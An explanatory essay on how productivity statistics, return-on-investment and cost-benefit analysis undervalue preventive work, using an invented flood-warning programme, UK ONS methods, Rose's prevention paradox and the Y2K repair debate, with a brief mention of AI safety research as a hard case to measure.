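# Measuring the value of prevention: productivity statistics, cost-benefit analysis and AI safety research

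## Preventive work, diffuse benefits and the measures applied to them

Preventive work is work that people pay for now to lower the chance or severity of a later harm. Examples include vaccination, building inspection, flood defence, military deterrence and research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious damage. Governments and charities pay for much of this work. To decide how much to buy and from whom, they borrow measures from economics and official statistics, such as productivity ratios, returns on investment and cost-benefit comparisons. These measures are easiest to use when somebody receives a service and can report what it was worth. They are harder to apply to prevention because it succeeds when something does not happen.

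### An invented flood-warning programme

In an invented example, a river region with one million residents spends £10m a year on a flood-warning programme of river gauges, a forecasting office and sirens. The programme lowers each resident's annual chance of dying in a flood from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Expected deaths fall from thirty a year to twenty, so the programme averts ten a year, at an annual cost of £10 per resident.

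Nobody can identify the people the sirens save. In an average year, twenty of the million residents drown despite the sirens, and the local paper prints their names. About 999,970 would have survived the year's floods anyway, and the other ten are alive because of the programme. A woman who left her cellar when the siren sounded may suspect that she is one of the ten, but she cannot know whether the water would have caught her. A gain like this, spread over many people who each gain little and usually cannot be identified, is called a diffuse benefit. At the start of the year, each resident can expect the programme to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which is far too small a change to notice.

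The claim that the programme averts ten deaths depends on the risk without sirens being 3 in 100,000, which nobody can observe while the sirens are working. This risk is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance on appraising public spending, calls the counterfactual "business as usual" and distinguishes it from doing nothing. Without sirens, residents would still watch the river and listen to the weather forecast, and the fire brigade would still send boats. The Treasury calls the safety these efforts would achieve anyway "deadweight", and credits the programme only with the additional safety ("additionality"). An appraiser who overstates the danger of business as usual therefore overstates the programme's benefit. If the true risk without sirens were 2.5 in 100,000, the programme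 would avert five deaths a year instead of ten and the cost per death averted would double, even though nothing observable in the region would be different.

Official definitions of prevention can be narrower than the one used here. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) defines preventative services as those that efficiently reduce demand for later, costlier services, such as family support that keeps children out of residential homes. The flood programme meets that definition only to the extent that it reduces the need for rescue boats and hospital beds, even if it keeps ten people alive.

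### Why markets supply too little prevention

A company could try to sell the warnings. Suppose every resident would pay up to £12 a year for the cut in risk, so that together they value the programme at £12m, more than its £10m cost. The company still fails, because a siren loud enough to warn the subscribers also warns their neighbours. Each resident can keep the £12 and lose nothing as long as enough others pay. If one resident in ten subscribes, the company takes in only £1.2m, and the service soon shuts down for everyone.

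Economists call a service like this a public good. HM Treasury defines a public good as one whose use nobody can restrict (non-excludability) and where one person's use leaves no less for anyone else (non-rivalry). Flood defences and national security are standard examples. Many preventive goods lack these properties. A smoke alarm mainly protects the household that buys it, and shops sell smoke alarms without help from the state.

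The other common reason for undersupply is an externality, an effect of a transaction on people who are neither its buyer nor its seller. A landowner who fells a wood upstream of a town and sells the timber may increase flooding there. Neither he nor the timber merchant pays for the flooded cellars, so neither has a financial reason to prevent the flooding. Externalities can also be positive, and prevention often produces them. *Standards of Evidence for Conducting and Reporting Economic Evaluations in Prevention Science* traces the shortage of private investment to these external benefits, which individual buyers struggle to take into account. Governments and philanthropic groups are therefore the main funders.

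The problem remains when government makes the decision, because each voter has as little at stake as each customer had. Masters and colleagues, in *Return on investment of public health interventions*, observe that the benefits of population-wide health spending are large and certain for the population as a whole but look small and uncertain to an individual voter. Most of the benefits also arrive after the politicians who approved the money have left office. Masters and colleagues add that public health is often considered a politically soft target for budget cuts, and point to major reductions in the UK. In the invented region, if a council closed the siren network, each resident would lose £12 worth of safety, and few would attend a public meeting over that amount.

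### Four questions and four measures

Customers and voters reveal little about what prevention is worth, so someone has to estimate it. People tend to mix up four different questions when they do.

| Question | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work use few resources for what it produces? | Productivity | volume of output ÷ volume of inputs |
| Does it save the budget money? | Return on investment, budget version | (budget savings − cost) ÷ cost |
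| How much of one outcome does the money buy? | Cost-effectiveness | extra cost ÷ extra units of outcome |
| Do total gains exceed total costs? | Cost-benefit analysis | present value of benefits − present value of costs |

One way to distinguish such measures is by the inputs and outcomes they include. Every evaluation involves this choice, which Lauer, Morton and colleagues (2020) call a "table of accounts" in *What counts in economic evaluations in health*. Two analysts can study the same programme, make no mistakes and still report very different results because they included different things.

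Measuring productivity requires distinguishing outputs from outcomes. HM Treasury defines an output as a product or service created from inputs, and an outcome as the change that results. The flood programme's inputs are forecasters and gauges, its outputs are warnings, and its outcome is fewer deaths. If the office issues 40 warnings one year and 50 the next with the same staff and equipment, its productivity rises by 25%. But if the ten extra warnings were false alarms, residents may begin to ignore the sirens, and deaths could rise while productivity improves.

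The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the UK's public service productivity figures, narrows this gap by adjusting some outputs for quality. It also states that its estimates do not measure value for money or show whether a service achieves all its desired outcomes. Nor do they show whether a service bought its inputs at the lowest possible cost, because the ratio compares volumes. A council that pays twice as much as another for the same sirens looks equally productive. Statisticians usually weight different services by unit cost when combining them into one output figure, since the services have no prices, and this creates a further problem for prevention.

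**Return on investment.** Suppose the warnings save £4m a year in rescue and hospital spending. On a £10m budget, that is a return of −60%. The ten survivors don't enter this calculation, except perhaps as a cost if they later draw state pensions, so the return cannot show whether people are better off.

The term "return on investment" is confusing because many analysts use it for something much broader. *Analyses of the return on investment of public health interventions* (Turner, Hori and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies published between 2018 and mid-2021. Seventy of them (59%) appeared to count only fiscal or other tangible savings, while the other 48 also put a money value on health. Under the broader usage, the flood programme's benefits are the £4m of savings plus the £12m that residents would pay for their safety, so its return for the same year is (16 − 10) ÷ 10, or +60%, rather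 than the −60% obtained by counting only the savings.

*An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* (Turner, Archer and colleagues, 2021) describes how many people misread a systematic review that reported a median return of 14.3 to 1 for public health interventions. They took it to mean that each £1 spent would save the public sector £14.30 in cash, although much of the benefit would never reach a public account. The Treasury's "return on public sector cost" is easy to misread in the same way. Analysts calculate it by taking all the social benefits that can be valued in money, subtracting costs that fall outside the public sector, and dividing the result by the cost to the public sector.

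**Cost-effectiveness.** The flood programme spends £10m to avert ten deaths, or £1m per death averted. An analyst who first subtracts the £4m of savings would report £600,000. If river wardens could avert the same number of deaths for £7m, the region should prefer them. The formula uses extra cost and extra outcome because the comparison is always with an alternative. To show the danger of skipping this comparison, Turner and colleagues describe a hypothetical treatment whose benefits exceed its cost, but which is more expensive and less effective than the one doctors already use.

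An analyst who knows the cost per death averted still needs a separate threshold to judge whether averting a death is worth £1m. Turner and colleagues mention £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by health) as an example. The measure also handles only one kind of outcome at a time, so a flood wall that protects a thousand houses but no lives would score zero on deaths averted.

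In **cost-benefit analysis**, the analyst converts every gain and loss into money and discounts later amounts, reducing them to their value today. The flood programme's yearly benefits are £16m and its costs £10m, for a net gain of £6m and a benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs) of 1.6. Most of the benefit comes from the £12 that each resident would pay for a 1 in 100,000 cut in risk. Across 100,000 people, that cut prevents one expected death, and the £1.2m they would pay in total is what economists call the value of a statistical life. Cost-benefit analysis therefore needs what Lauer and colleagues call a "table of values" on top of the table of accounts, and they see this as the source of both its appeal and its vulnerability. In this example, costs would exceed benefits only if residents valued the cut in risk at less than £6 each. HM Treasury asks officials to report such break-even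 points, which it calls switching values.

The ratio is less stable than the net gain. An analyst who treats the £4m of avoided spending as a reduction in cost gets 12 ÷ 6, a ratio of 2.0 instead of 1.6, while the net gain stays at £6m. HM Treasury warns of the same ambiguity in the treatment of carbon emissions. Turner and colleagues see comparison across sectors, such as a health policy against a road, as a main attraction of cost-benefit analysis, but HM Treasury tells officials to use its summary figures only to compare options that serve the same objective. A positive net gain does not show who receives the benefits or whether the budget can bear the cost, and it leaves out any gain that nobody managed to price.

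### What critics and defenders disagree about

Critics say that these measures miss or distort what prevention is worth, sometimes because people have applied a measure to the wrong question. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Measuring productivity and the impact of prevention* points out that better prevention can make hospitals look less productive. Its example is a measure of health service productivity from York, which fell by over 24% between 2019/20 and 2020/21. Hospitals had initially cancelled planned treatment to help prevent Covid-19 infections, and the measure did not include the health benefits of the infections prevented. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals in many other ways, so the 24% fall is not an estimate of how much prevention the measure missed. But it does show how a fall in treatments can look like failure even when it was partly meant to protect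 people.

A related complaint is that prevention is held to a double standard. *Public health economics*, a review of guidance on evaluating public health measures, describes a growing expectation that such measures should save money in the long run, and notes that funders do not routinely ask this of surgery or new drugs. The complaint seems right, but it applies only to the budget test. Someone who accepts it can still ask preventive measures to show a reasonable cost per year of healthy life, as new drugs often must.

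The objection to cost-benefit analysis is harder to answer by switching measures. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) argues that benefit-cost ratios have come to dominate decisions even though they often fail to capture benefits that are hard to measure, such as social impacts. In its *Green Book Review 2025*, HM Treasury acknowledged that stakeholders had complained of an over-emphasis on these ratios. The 2026 guidance tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below a threshold, and says that even a proposal with a ratio below one may be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can express in money. On paper, the UK government has accepted a good part of the criticism, but officials must still use their own judgement to weigh unpriced benefits against priced ones.

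Defenders of measurement reply that prevention does worse when nobody counts it. A joint statement on the website of the Institute for Government, a UK think tank, backs proposals to define preventive spending and track it separately. One version, from the think tank Demos and the Health Foundation, would separate preventive budgets from day-to-day spending and capital investment so that the Treasury could hold departments to account for long-term investment. The defenders' worry is plausible given what Masters and colleagues report about cuts, since a department that needs savings quickly can easily treat an unmeasured benefit as zero. But a new budget line would record only what a department spends on prevention, so the flood programme would appear as £10m whether it averted ten deaths or none.

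Counting is hardest to justify when the harm is rare and very large. HM Treasury notes that the ranges officials normally report around their estimates often do not adequately capture such "tail risks", and gives a potential pandemic as an example. AI safety research is a hard case because the worst harms it aims to prevent have no past frequency from which to estimate what would happen without it, and its benefits would be spread over almost everyone, including people not yet born. Its outputs are mostly findings and techniques that AI developers may not adopt, so even clearly successful research can be many uncertain steps from preventing any harm.

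## How productivity statistics count prevention

Weighting public services by unit cost affects a large part of the economy. The public sector accounts for around 20% of UK GDP, according to The Productivity Institute's *Public Sector Productivity*. This weighting undervalues prevention, which is often cheap compared with the harm it averts.

### Counting services that have no price

The ONS counts activities, such as operations, GP appointments and pupils in school. It multiplies each count by the cost of one unit, which statisticians call a cost weight. Suppose a small clinic performs 100 operations at £6,000 each and 10,000 appointments at £40 each. Its output is £600,000 plus £400,000, or £1m. If appointments rise by 10% the next year, output rises by £40,000, or 4%. The ONS keeps the old unit costs for this comparison so that a pay rise for surgeons does not count as extra surgery. It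 then divides output by inputs, which are labour, goods and services, and the wear on buildings and equipment, all adjusted for inflation.

The principles behind these figures come from the 2005 Atkinson Review, led by the economist Tony Atkinson. It ranks direct counts of activity above indirect estimates, and accepts cost weights because nobody could yet apply estimates of what the services were worth. The National Statistician's review of March 2025 keeps these principles and also expresses reservations about cost weights, which the UK Statistics Authority calls "not a strong metric". The reviewers' one argument for cost weights is that a provider would not supply a service that cost more than the provider thought it was worth, so the cost is a minimum estimate of the value.

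Prevention may be worth far more than it costs to produce. The economist Martin Weale argues in *Public health measures and the National Accounts* that measuring preventive medicine by its cost of production significantly understates its value.

Cost weights can also make an efficient change look like a loss. A hospital that moves simple knee replacements from overnight stays to day surgery does the same number of operations for less money. If day surgery has its own, lower weight, the hospital's measured output falls. The UK's merger of six welfare benefits into Universal Credit is a more extreme case. Counting case files of equal cost could have shown productivity falling by up to 86%, although the merger was meant to remove duplicated work.

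The ONS has since corrected both measures. It gives equivalent hospital treatments the same weight whether or not the patient stays overnight, and it weights Universal Credit claims by the value of the benefits they replace. So the ONS will depart from simple cost weights when it has good evidence that two services are worth the same. Prevention is harder to weight this way because it has to be compared with a hospital stay that never happens.

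After weighting its counts, the ONS adjusts some of them for quality. For hospital treatment, the adjustment uses survival rates, waiting times and the estimated health gain over a patient's remaining life. In 2023, the output of courts, prisons, probation and fire services rose by 2.9% before quality adjustment and fell by 4.7% after it. The ONS attributes the difference to slower courts, worse reoffending and less safe prisons.

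These services try to prevent reoffending, so quality adjustment already gives them some credit for averted harm. Since March 2026 the ONS has made a similar adjustment to tax output, based on the "tax gap", the difference between the tax due and the tax that HM Revenue and Customs collects. The reviewers class tax enforcement as preventive because it deters non-payment. But reoffending and unpaid tax can rise or fall for many reasons outside a service's control, so these adjustments credit a service for improvements whether or not the service caused them.

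### Services whose productivity never changes

For some services, the ONS has no suitable activity to count, so it assumes that the volume of output equals the volume of inputs, a convention it calls "inputs = outputs". Because productivity is output divided by inputs, productivity growth for these services is zero by definition.

In 2023, the ONS measured 61.9% of public service output directly. Most of the rest follows the convention that output equals inputs, including all of defence (9.1% of spending) and a mixed group that contains housing and environmental protection (16.1%). Defence inputs grew by 2.4% that year, so measured defence output did too. The figure would have been the same whether the new equipment had deterred an invasion or been wasted.

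The ONS combined the two methods in its first estimates of police productivity, published in March 2026. It counts criminal cases when the police close them, and gives more weight to a case that ends in a charge than to one that ends without a suspect. It also counts missing-person investigations and road collisions that involve death or serious injury. For crime prevention, it still uses the "inputs = outputs" method.

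Suppose a police force prevents enough burglaries that it has 20% fewer to investigate, while its staff and budget stay the same. The counted part of its output falls and the prevention part is still valued at what it cost, so measured productivity falls. The same would happen if the police made the roads safer and had fewer fatal collisions to attend. Police output rose by 4.9% in 2023, mainly because forces closed more cases. That is good news if they became better at solving crimes, but an increase in crime would also give them more cases to close.

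### A £1m programme in a £10m health service

A hypothetical health service has inputs of £10m and cost-weighted output of £10m, so its productivity is 1.00. It then spends an extra £1m on prevention and averts 500 hospital admissions that would have cost £4,000 each, or £2m in total. The effect on productivity depends on whether the hospital can reduce its costs and on how the statistician values the prevention.

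| Hospital costs | Value given to prevention | Inputs | Output | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by £2m | Its cost, £1m | £9m | £9m | 1.00 |
| Stay fixed | Its cost, £1m | £11m | £9m | 0.82 |
| Fall by £2m | Costs it avoids, £2m | £9m | £10m | 1.11 |
| Stay fixed | Costs it avoids, £2m | £11m | £10m | 0.91 |

With ordinary cost weights, this programme can at best leave measured productivity unchanged. The service has saved £1m overall and kept 500 people out of hospital, but its output has fallen by the same proportion as its inputs. If the hospital still has to pay for the same wards and nurses, measured productivity falls by 18%. In practice, managers might fill the empty beds with 500 people from the waiting list. Output and inputs would then both be £11m, and productivity would return to 1.00.

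The table also puts the spending and the averted admissions in the same year, but a diabetes prevention programme may take much longer to reduce admissions. In its first year it would add £1m to both sides of the ratio. The hospital would have fewer patients in some later year, but nothing in that year's figures would link the drop to the earlier spending.

### The avoided-cost formula and Weale's alternative

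The 2025 review proposed a valuation like the one in the last two rows of the table. Its formula for the value of a preventive service is

avoided cost = reduction in the probability of using a later service × cost of that later service.

If the hypothetical programme costs £100 per person and lowers each person's chance of a £4,000 admission by 5 percentage points, each place is worth 0.05 × £4,000, or £200. Ordinary cost weighting would value it at £100.

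Recommendation 6 is to do further work on which services count as preventive, then value them with this formula. Recommendation 7 would let statisticians use the result as a weight for a preselected list of services, where they have high-quality data on the effects. The review gives the formula both with and without discounting of the later cost. Discounting makes little difference for a flu vaccine, but matters a good deal for a programme whose savings arrive in twenty years.

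To use the formula, the ONS would have to pair each preventive service in advance with the service it prevents, so that nobody could pick a favourable comparison afterwards. It would also need the cost of the later service, which should be easy to find, and sound evidence that the preventive service reduces use of the later one. The reviewers suggest looking for that evidence in the Cabinet Office's registry of government evaluations.

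Weale, whom the reviewers commissioned to study the problem, had proposed a broader method. He tested it on the Diabetes Prevention Programme, which offers lifestyle classes to people at risk of the disease. He treats a new preventive service like any new product, which has no price in the year before it appears. Statisticians can fill that gap with a reservation price, the price at which demand would fall to zero. Weale (2025), in *New Medical Treatments, Quality Improvements and Public Health Measures*, bases this price partly on gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). When the service arrives at its actual, lower cost, statisticians record a fall in price. Volume is spending divided by price, so the same spending then counts as a higher volume.

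Suppose each of the 500 people spared an admission in the invented health service also gains a tenth of a QALY, and a QALY is worth £20,000. Their gains are worth £1m in total. Adding the £2m of avoided costs gives the programme a reservation price of £3m, compared with its actual cost of £1m. Valued at this reservation price, the programme raises total output to £11m. If hospital costs fall as before, productivity is 11 ÷ 9, or 1.22.

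Weale also describes a satellite account, a separate set of figures kept alongside the main national accounts. In it, statisticians would add the programme's QALY gains and cost savings, subtract its costs, and compare the result with the net benefit of medical services as a whole. The comparison requires estimating all the QALYs that healthcare produces, which Weale acknowledges is difficult in practice.

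The reviewers deferred the QALY proposal. They pointed out that people also become healthier by giving up smoking or eating better, and that Atkinson's principle of attribution forbids crediting a public service with value it did not create. Weale answered that a sound evaluation of cause and effect solves this problem. The reviewers agreed, but wanted to know how many such evaluations exist. They also worried that adjusting for diabetes alone would shift money to diabetes from conditions that nobody had measured.

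Hospitals already record what an admission costs, so the ONS could count avoided costs by adapting its existing method, without first deciding how much health the NHS produces. This is a better reason to start with avoided costs and postpone QALYs than the difficulty of attribution, since both measures need evidence that the programme caused the change. The worry about uneven coverage also applies to both.

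Neither method would change the headline figures much at first. Weale (2025), in *Preventative Medicine*, allows for new services whose benefits are several times their cost, but finds that the diabetes programme has only a small effect on the gross output of medical services. ESCoE, the research centre that published his work, presents the general framework as the more useful result in its project summary, *Improving measurement of public sector productivity*. The ONS provisionally estimates that healthcare productivity grew by 1.1% in 2025, with a 95% interval from −3.6% to 5.7% that indicates how much later revisions might change the figure. The effect of a single small programme would be very hard to detect within that range.

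### Where the avoided-cost formula fails

The formula depends on a probability that somebody estimated earlier, perhaps in another place. Suppose an evaluation found a reduction of 5 percentage points, and the ONS therefore credits the invented programme with £2m every year, but the programme later gets worse. The figures below assume that hospital costs follow the number of admissions.

| Admissions actually averted | Inputs | Output | Productivity |
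|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | £9m | £10m | 1.11 |
| 250 | £10m | £11m | 1.10 |
| 0 | £11m | £12m | 1.09 |

A programme that prevents nothing looks almost as productive as one that works. It keeps its £2m credit, and the admissions it failed to prevent also count as hospital output. The reviewers recognise that these probabilities may change, and say that most fixed factors of this kind in the UK national accounts would be revised every five years. The invented programme could therefore be useless for several years before the statistics showed it. The original evaluation also has to be good, and methods for establishing causation have their own difficulties.

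Another problem remains even when the probability is right. If hospital costs fall in line with admissions, the gain in prevention output equals the loss in hospital output, so the total stays at £10m. Productivity then rises only if inputs fall, which requires the programme to save more than it costs. A £1m programme that averted 200 admissions would save £0.8m, leaving inputs at £10.2m and productivity at 0.98, compared with 1.00 under ordinary cost weights.

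The review avoids this result by defining preventive services as those that cost less than the spending they avoid, so the second programme would presumably keep its ordinary cost weight. But the correction then credits prevention only when it saves money. The 200 people who stayed out of hospital might think the programme well worth a net £0.2m. The calculation would leave out their relief from pain and their extra years of healthy life, because the formula values an averted amputation only at the cost of the surgery.

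The fixed-cost rows of the earlier table are a weaker objection. When the hospital cannot reduce its costs, productivity is 0.91 even with the more generous valuation, which seems fair for a service that spends £1m more and releases no resources. The figure still omits the gain to patients, but that is a fault in how output is valued, and treating hospital costs differently would not fix it.

### Capacity that waits for an emergency

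Some preventive spending buys equipment or buildings that everyone hopes will not be needed. The reviewers call this "latent capability". Their example is the Nightingale hospitals, which the NHS set up during the Covid-19 pandemic and, by their account, did not use in the end. If the invented health service spent £0.5m a year on a reserve ward, its inputs would rise to £10.5m while its output stayed at £10m, so its productivity would fall to 0.95. If a surge of patients then arrived, productivity would jump, even though the useful decision, to keep a reserve ward, had been made years earlier.

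The reviewers ask how the ONS would have treated a Nightingale hospital that stood empty through 2021 and filled up in 2022. One option is to count reserve capacity as output when the service builds it, using "inputs = outputs". This removes the penalty for being prepared, but a badly placed hospital would count for as much as a well-placed one that cost the same. Another is to treat the reserve as insurance, which produces output every year whether or not the emergency comes. The ONS would then have to define that output.

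Moving away from the traditional treatment would also require reliable data on how likely the emergency is. In Recommendation 8, the reviewers therefore call only for research into cases where the ONS could test a new method. They do not consider this a priority, because they think such cases are few and relatively small outside defence.

Defence has the largest reserves, which consist of stored weapons and ammunition, and it also aims to deter attacks. The UK Statistics Authority proposes that the ONS explore using the Ministry of Defence's new measure of readiness, which officials can assess in peacetime. The measure could distinguish a working stockpile from a neglected one, but it would not show whether the stockpile had deterred anyone.

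### What the ONS has changed since the review

So far, the ONS has mostly widened the range of preventive services it counts. In spring 2024, while the review was under way, it added alcohol and drug treatment and stop-smoking services that councils buy from providers outside the NHS. In spring 2025 it planned to add screening in England for bowel, breast and cervical cancer and for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery.

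These changes fix an obvious omission but leave the weights unchanged. The UK Statistics Authority acknowledged in the review that the ONS had not yet been able to apply the new weighting to preventive healthcare, and said that doing so should remain a priority. The ONS's account of its improvements for March 2026 covers policing, social security, tax and education, among other areas, but does not include avoided-cost weighting. Its stated priorities for 2027 are policing and immigration, public order and safety, and adult social care.

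From 2020, the ONS included Covid-19 tests, contact tracing and vaccinations in healthcare output, and they contributed sizeably to it until 2022. But the ONS valued each vaccination at its cost, regardless of how many infections it prevented.

### When the count becomes a target

Managers may behave differently once their budgets depend on a statistic. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target. This happens because it may be easier to raise the number than to improve the service.

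The ONS measures hospital activity in "finished consultant episodes", so a patient who moves from one consultant to another during a single stay adds an extra unit of activity. Researchers at the University of York count the whole stay once, so extra transfers cannot raise output. The reviewers want the ONS to consider switching to the person-level data that York uses. A hospital whose funding depended on episodes would have a reason to move patients between consultants, though the reviewers do not claim that any hospital has done so to improve its figures.

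Avoided-cost weights would also let providers raise their measured output without preventing many hospital admissions. In the invented programme, each £100 place counts as £200 of output. A provider with an enrolment target could fill its classes with people who are easy to recruit because they are healthy and have free time. Few of them would have gone to hospital without the classes, but each place would still count as £200.

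The case for targets is that managers already face incentives, and these can favour treatment over prevention. If output counts influence budgets and an averted admission adds nothing to output, a hospital has little financial reason to avert one. A rough weight for prevention could then do less damage than one that is far too low. NHS England already sets the price it pays hospitals for some treatments above or below cost to encourage better or cheaper methods. The ONS has looked at using these adjusted prices as weights in its statistics, but found them difficult to match to its cost data.

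An enrolment target is reasonable if the classes work for the people who attend, but it becomes a poor one when providers start choosing whom to enrol. The safeguard is to keep comparing participants' hospital admissions with those of similar people who did not take part, and to lower the £200 weight when the difference shrinks.

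## Estimating the harm that would have happened

The avoided-cost formula and the claim that flood sirens avert ten deaths a year both depend on what would have happened without prevention, which nobody can observe. Analysts can estimate this counterfactual from people who did not take part, places without the programme, or a model.

### Trials, comparison areas and models

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who receives the programme. They might put sirens in half of the flood region's districts and count deaths in both halves. Apart from chance differences, the halves then differ only in having sirens, so a lower death rate in the half with sirens is evidence that they work. This assumes that sirens in one district don't affect the next. If people in neighbouring districts without sirens hear them and leave their cellars too, deaths fall in both halves and the trial understates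 the benefit. Even a perfect trial measures the effect only in those districts and years. The same sirens may give less warning time in a mountain region with faster rivers.

When regions aren't chosen at random to receive sirens, analysts often use a similar region for comparison. Suppose deaths in the siren region fall from 30 to 20 a year, while deaths in a similar region without sirens fall from 30 to 26 because weather forecasts have improved everywhere. The analyst then credits the sirens with preventing 10 − 4 = 6 deaths a year. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two regions would have followed the same trend without sirens. An analyst can check whether they did so in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. The assumption often fails when a council buys sirens after a disaster. If 45 people drowned in the year before the purchase, deaths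 would probably have dropped back towards 30 even without sirens.

Sometimes a rule or an accident determines who gets protection much as a lottery would, which researchers call a natural experiment. If the government pays for sirens only in towns with more than 10,000 residents, towns of 9,900 and 10,100 should be nearly alike in other ways, so researchers can compare them to estimate the sirens' effect. The comparison is unreliable if something else changes at the same threshold, such as the right to a full-time fire station. It also provides little evidence about large cities.

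All these methods need some people or places without the programme for comparison. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was genetic, because the two groups would differ only in inherited susceptibility. A nationwide preventive programme creates the same difficulty because it leaves nobody outside the programme to compare with.

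A model can estimate an unmeasured final outcome from an intermediate one. Suppose the sirens prompt 2,000 more people a year to leave their cellars, and 1 in 200 of the people who stay behind drown. Multiplying the two gives ten deaths averted a year. This estimate is right only if the people who respond to the sirens were in as much danger as those who stay. If they are cautious people whose cellars rarely flood, their risk might be 1 in 500, and the sirens would avert four deaths a year.

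Manuel and colleagues used a model to compare ways of lowering cholesterol among Canadian adults. According to *Preventing coronary heart disease* (Jackson, Lynch and Harper, 2006), they assumed that the population-wide strategy would lower cholesterol by 2% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 2.7%. Such a model is useful for comparing strategies, but the link between cholesterol and deaths has to come from evidence outside it.

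### Real effects that stay invisible for years

Even a sound comparison can miss a real effect, because deaths vary by chance. If people drown independently of one another, a yearly count that averages 30 has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. Suppose sirens reduce the average from 30 to 20. The variances of the two counts add, so the difference between a year without sirens and a year with them has a standard deviation of √(30 + 20), or about 7, which is not much smaller than the expected difference of ten. In about one case in eleven, the first year with sirens would have at least as many deaths as the year before.

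The last column below gives the chance that the fall would pass the usual statistical test, which requires a difference of about two standard deviations.

| Years on each side | Expected fall in deaths | Standard deviation | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 29% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 52% |
| 5 | 50 | 16 | 89% |

An official who read "no significant effect" after one year as "no effect" would therefore close this working programme about seven times in ten. A significant result would also be misleading. With one year on each side, only a fall of 14 or more is significant, which overstates the true effect by at least 40%.

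The effect of prevention is much harder to detect when the harm is rarer. The region needs about four years of data from before the sirens and four from after to have an 80% chance of detecting their effect. If floods killed a tenth as many people and the sirens still cut deaths by a third, from three a year to two, it would need about 39 years of data from each period. At a hundredth of the original rate, with the same one-third reduction, it would need about 390.

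These figures are also optimistic, because floods often kill several people at once. If victims always died in groups of five, the standard deviation for a single pair of years would rise from 7 to 16, and the four years would become about twenty. A comparison area helps reduce bias but adds its own chance variation. In the earlier example, the estimate of six deaths averted has a standard deviation of about ten when the analyst has one year of data on each side.

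### Rose's prevention paradox

A programme can therefore save many lives without statisticians being able to detect the effect, and the people it protects have even less evidence of it. In *Strategy of prevention*, Rose (1981) coined the term "prevention paradox" for a measure that does a great deal for a population but offers little to each person who takes part, because most of them would have been fine without it, at least for many years. His examples include immunisation and seat belts.

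Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy, in which doctors find and treat the people in most danger, from a population strategy, which tries to lower everyone's risk a little. He favoured the population strategy as the long-term aim because it goes after the causes of a disease, and because the people at high risk may account for only a few of the cases. In his figures on Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest individual risk, but they had only about 1% of births and 13% of affected babies. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000, but they had about half of the affected babies because they had 78% of all births.

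Some later authors use Rose's term for this second observation. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, for example, applies it to conditions where most of the burden comes from people at low or moderate risk. Both claims are often true of the same case, but the flood region fits only Rose's definition. Every resident there faces the same risk, so there is no high-risk group, but each resident's chance of drowning still falls by only 1 in 100,000.

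Rose thought that small individual benefits weaken the motivation of both patients and doctors. Doctors who had eagerly begun giving anti-smoking advice became discouraged when only 5 or 10% of their patients quit, though across a whole country that would be a large number of people. He also warned that when each person gains very little, a very small side effect can cancel the benefit. If sirens caused panicked drivers to crash and killed 1 resident in 100,000 a year, the region would lose ten people on the roads, as many as the sirens saved from drowning. Those crashes would be as hard to detect as the benefit. Rose therefore wanted stronger evidence of safety for measures that add something new, such as a drug, than for measures that remove an unnatural exposure, such as smoke.

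### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 repairs

The "preparedness paradox" is that when preparations prevent a disaster, its absence can make them look like wasted effort. But people would also see no disaster if there had never been much danger.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the "millennium bug". Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. In the late 1990s, companies and governments checked and rewrote their code or replaced their equipment. *Y2K Aftermath* (US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) puts American spending at about $100bn and cites a private estimate as high as $225bn. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) puts worldwide spending at $300bn to $500bn but warns that the evidence behind those figures is weak.

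The new year brought hundreds of reported faults, including delayed Medicare payments and a partly disabled spy satellite. Staff fixed most of them quickly, and the senators concluded in February 2000 that none had caused serious disruption. But at the time, a hospital computer in Sheffield was miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, the hospital issued about 150 incorrect results and did not notice the error for four months. The hospital had told the women they were at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome when they were at high risk, so they missed the chance to consider further tests.

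The sceptics' main evidence comes from places that did less to prepare. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin notes that Italy's official coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, that Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem, and that many small American firms were not ready. None of them suffered much. He concludes that most of the money was wasted and that organisations should have repaired faults as they appeared ("fix on failure"), except in a few critical systems.

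Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Year 2000 services, replies that the late starters benefited from everyone else's work. Large customers had already pressed suppliers to correct their products. Repairs that cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 eventually cost a few pennies, because programmers had built tools to automate them. Italy also spent money on the problem. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 that put spending at about $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States, using telephone lines as a rough guide to how much technology each country had. The gap over the whole programme was probably wider, because the Americans had started earlier.

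Another reply is that the less prepared countries had less to lose. Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the research firm IDC claimed the world had overspent by $70bn. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. Quiggin accepts that this argument might hold for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, and he adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble. The records are also poor. According to the Senate Special Committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many there.

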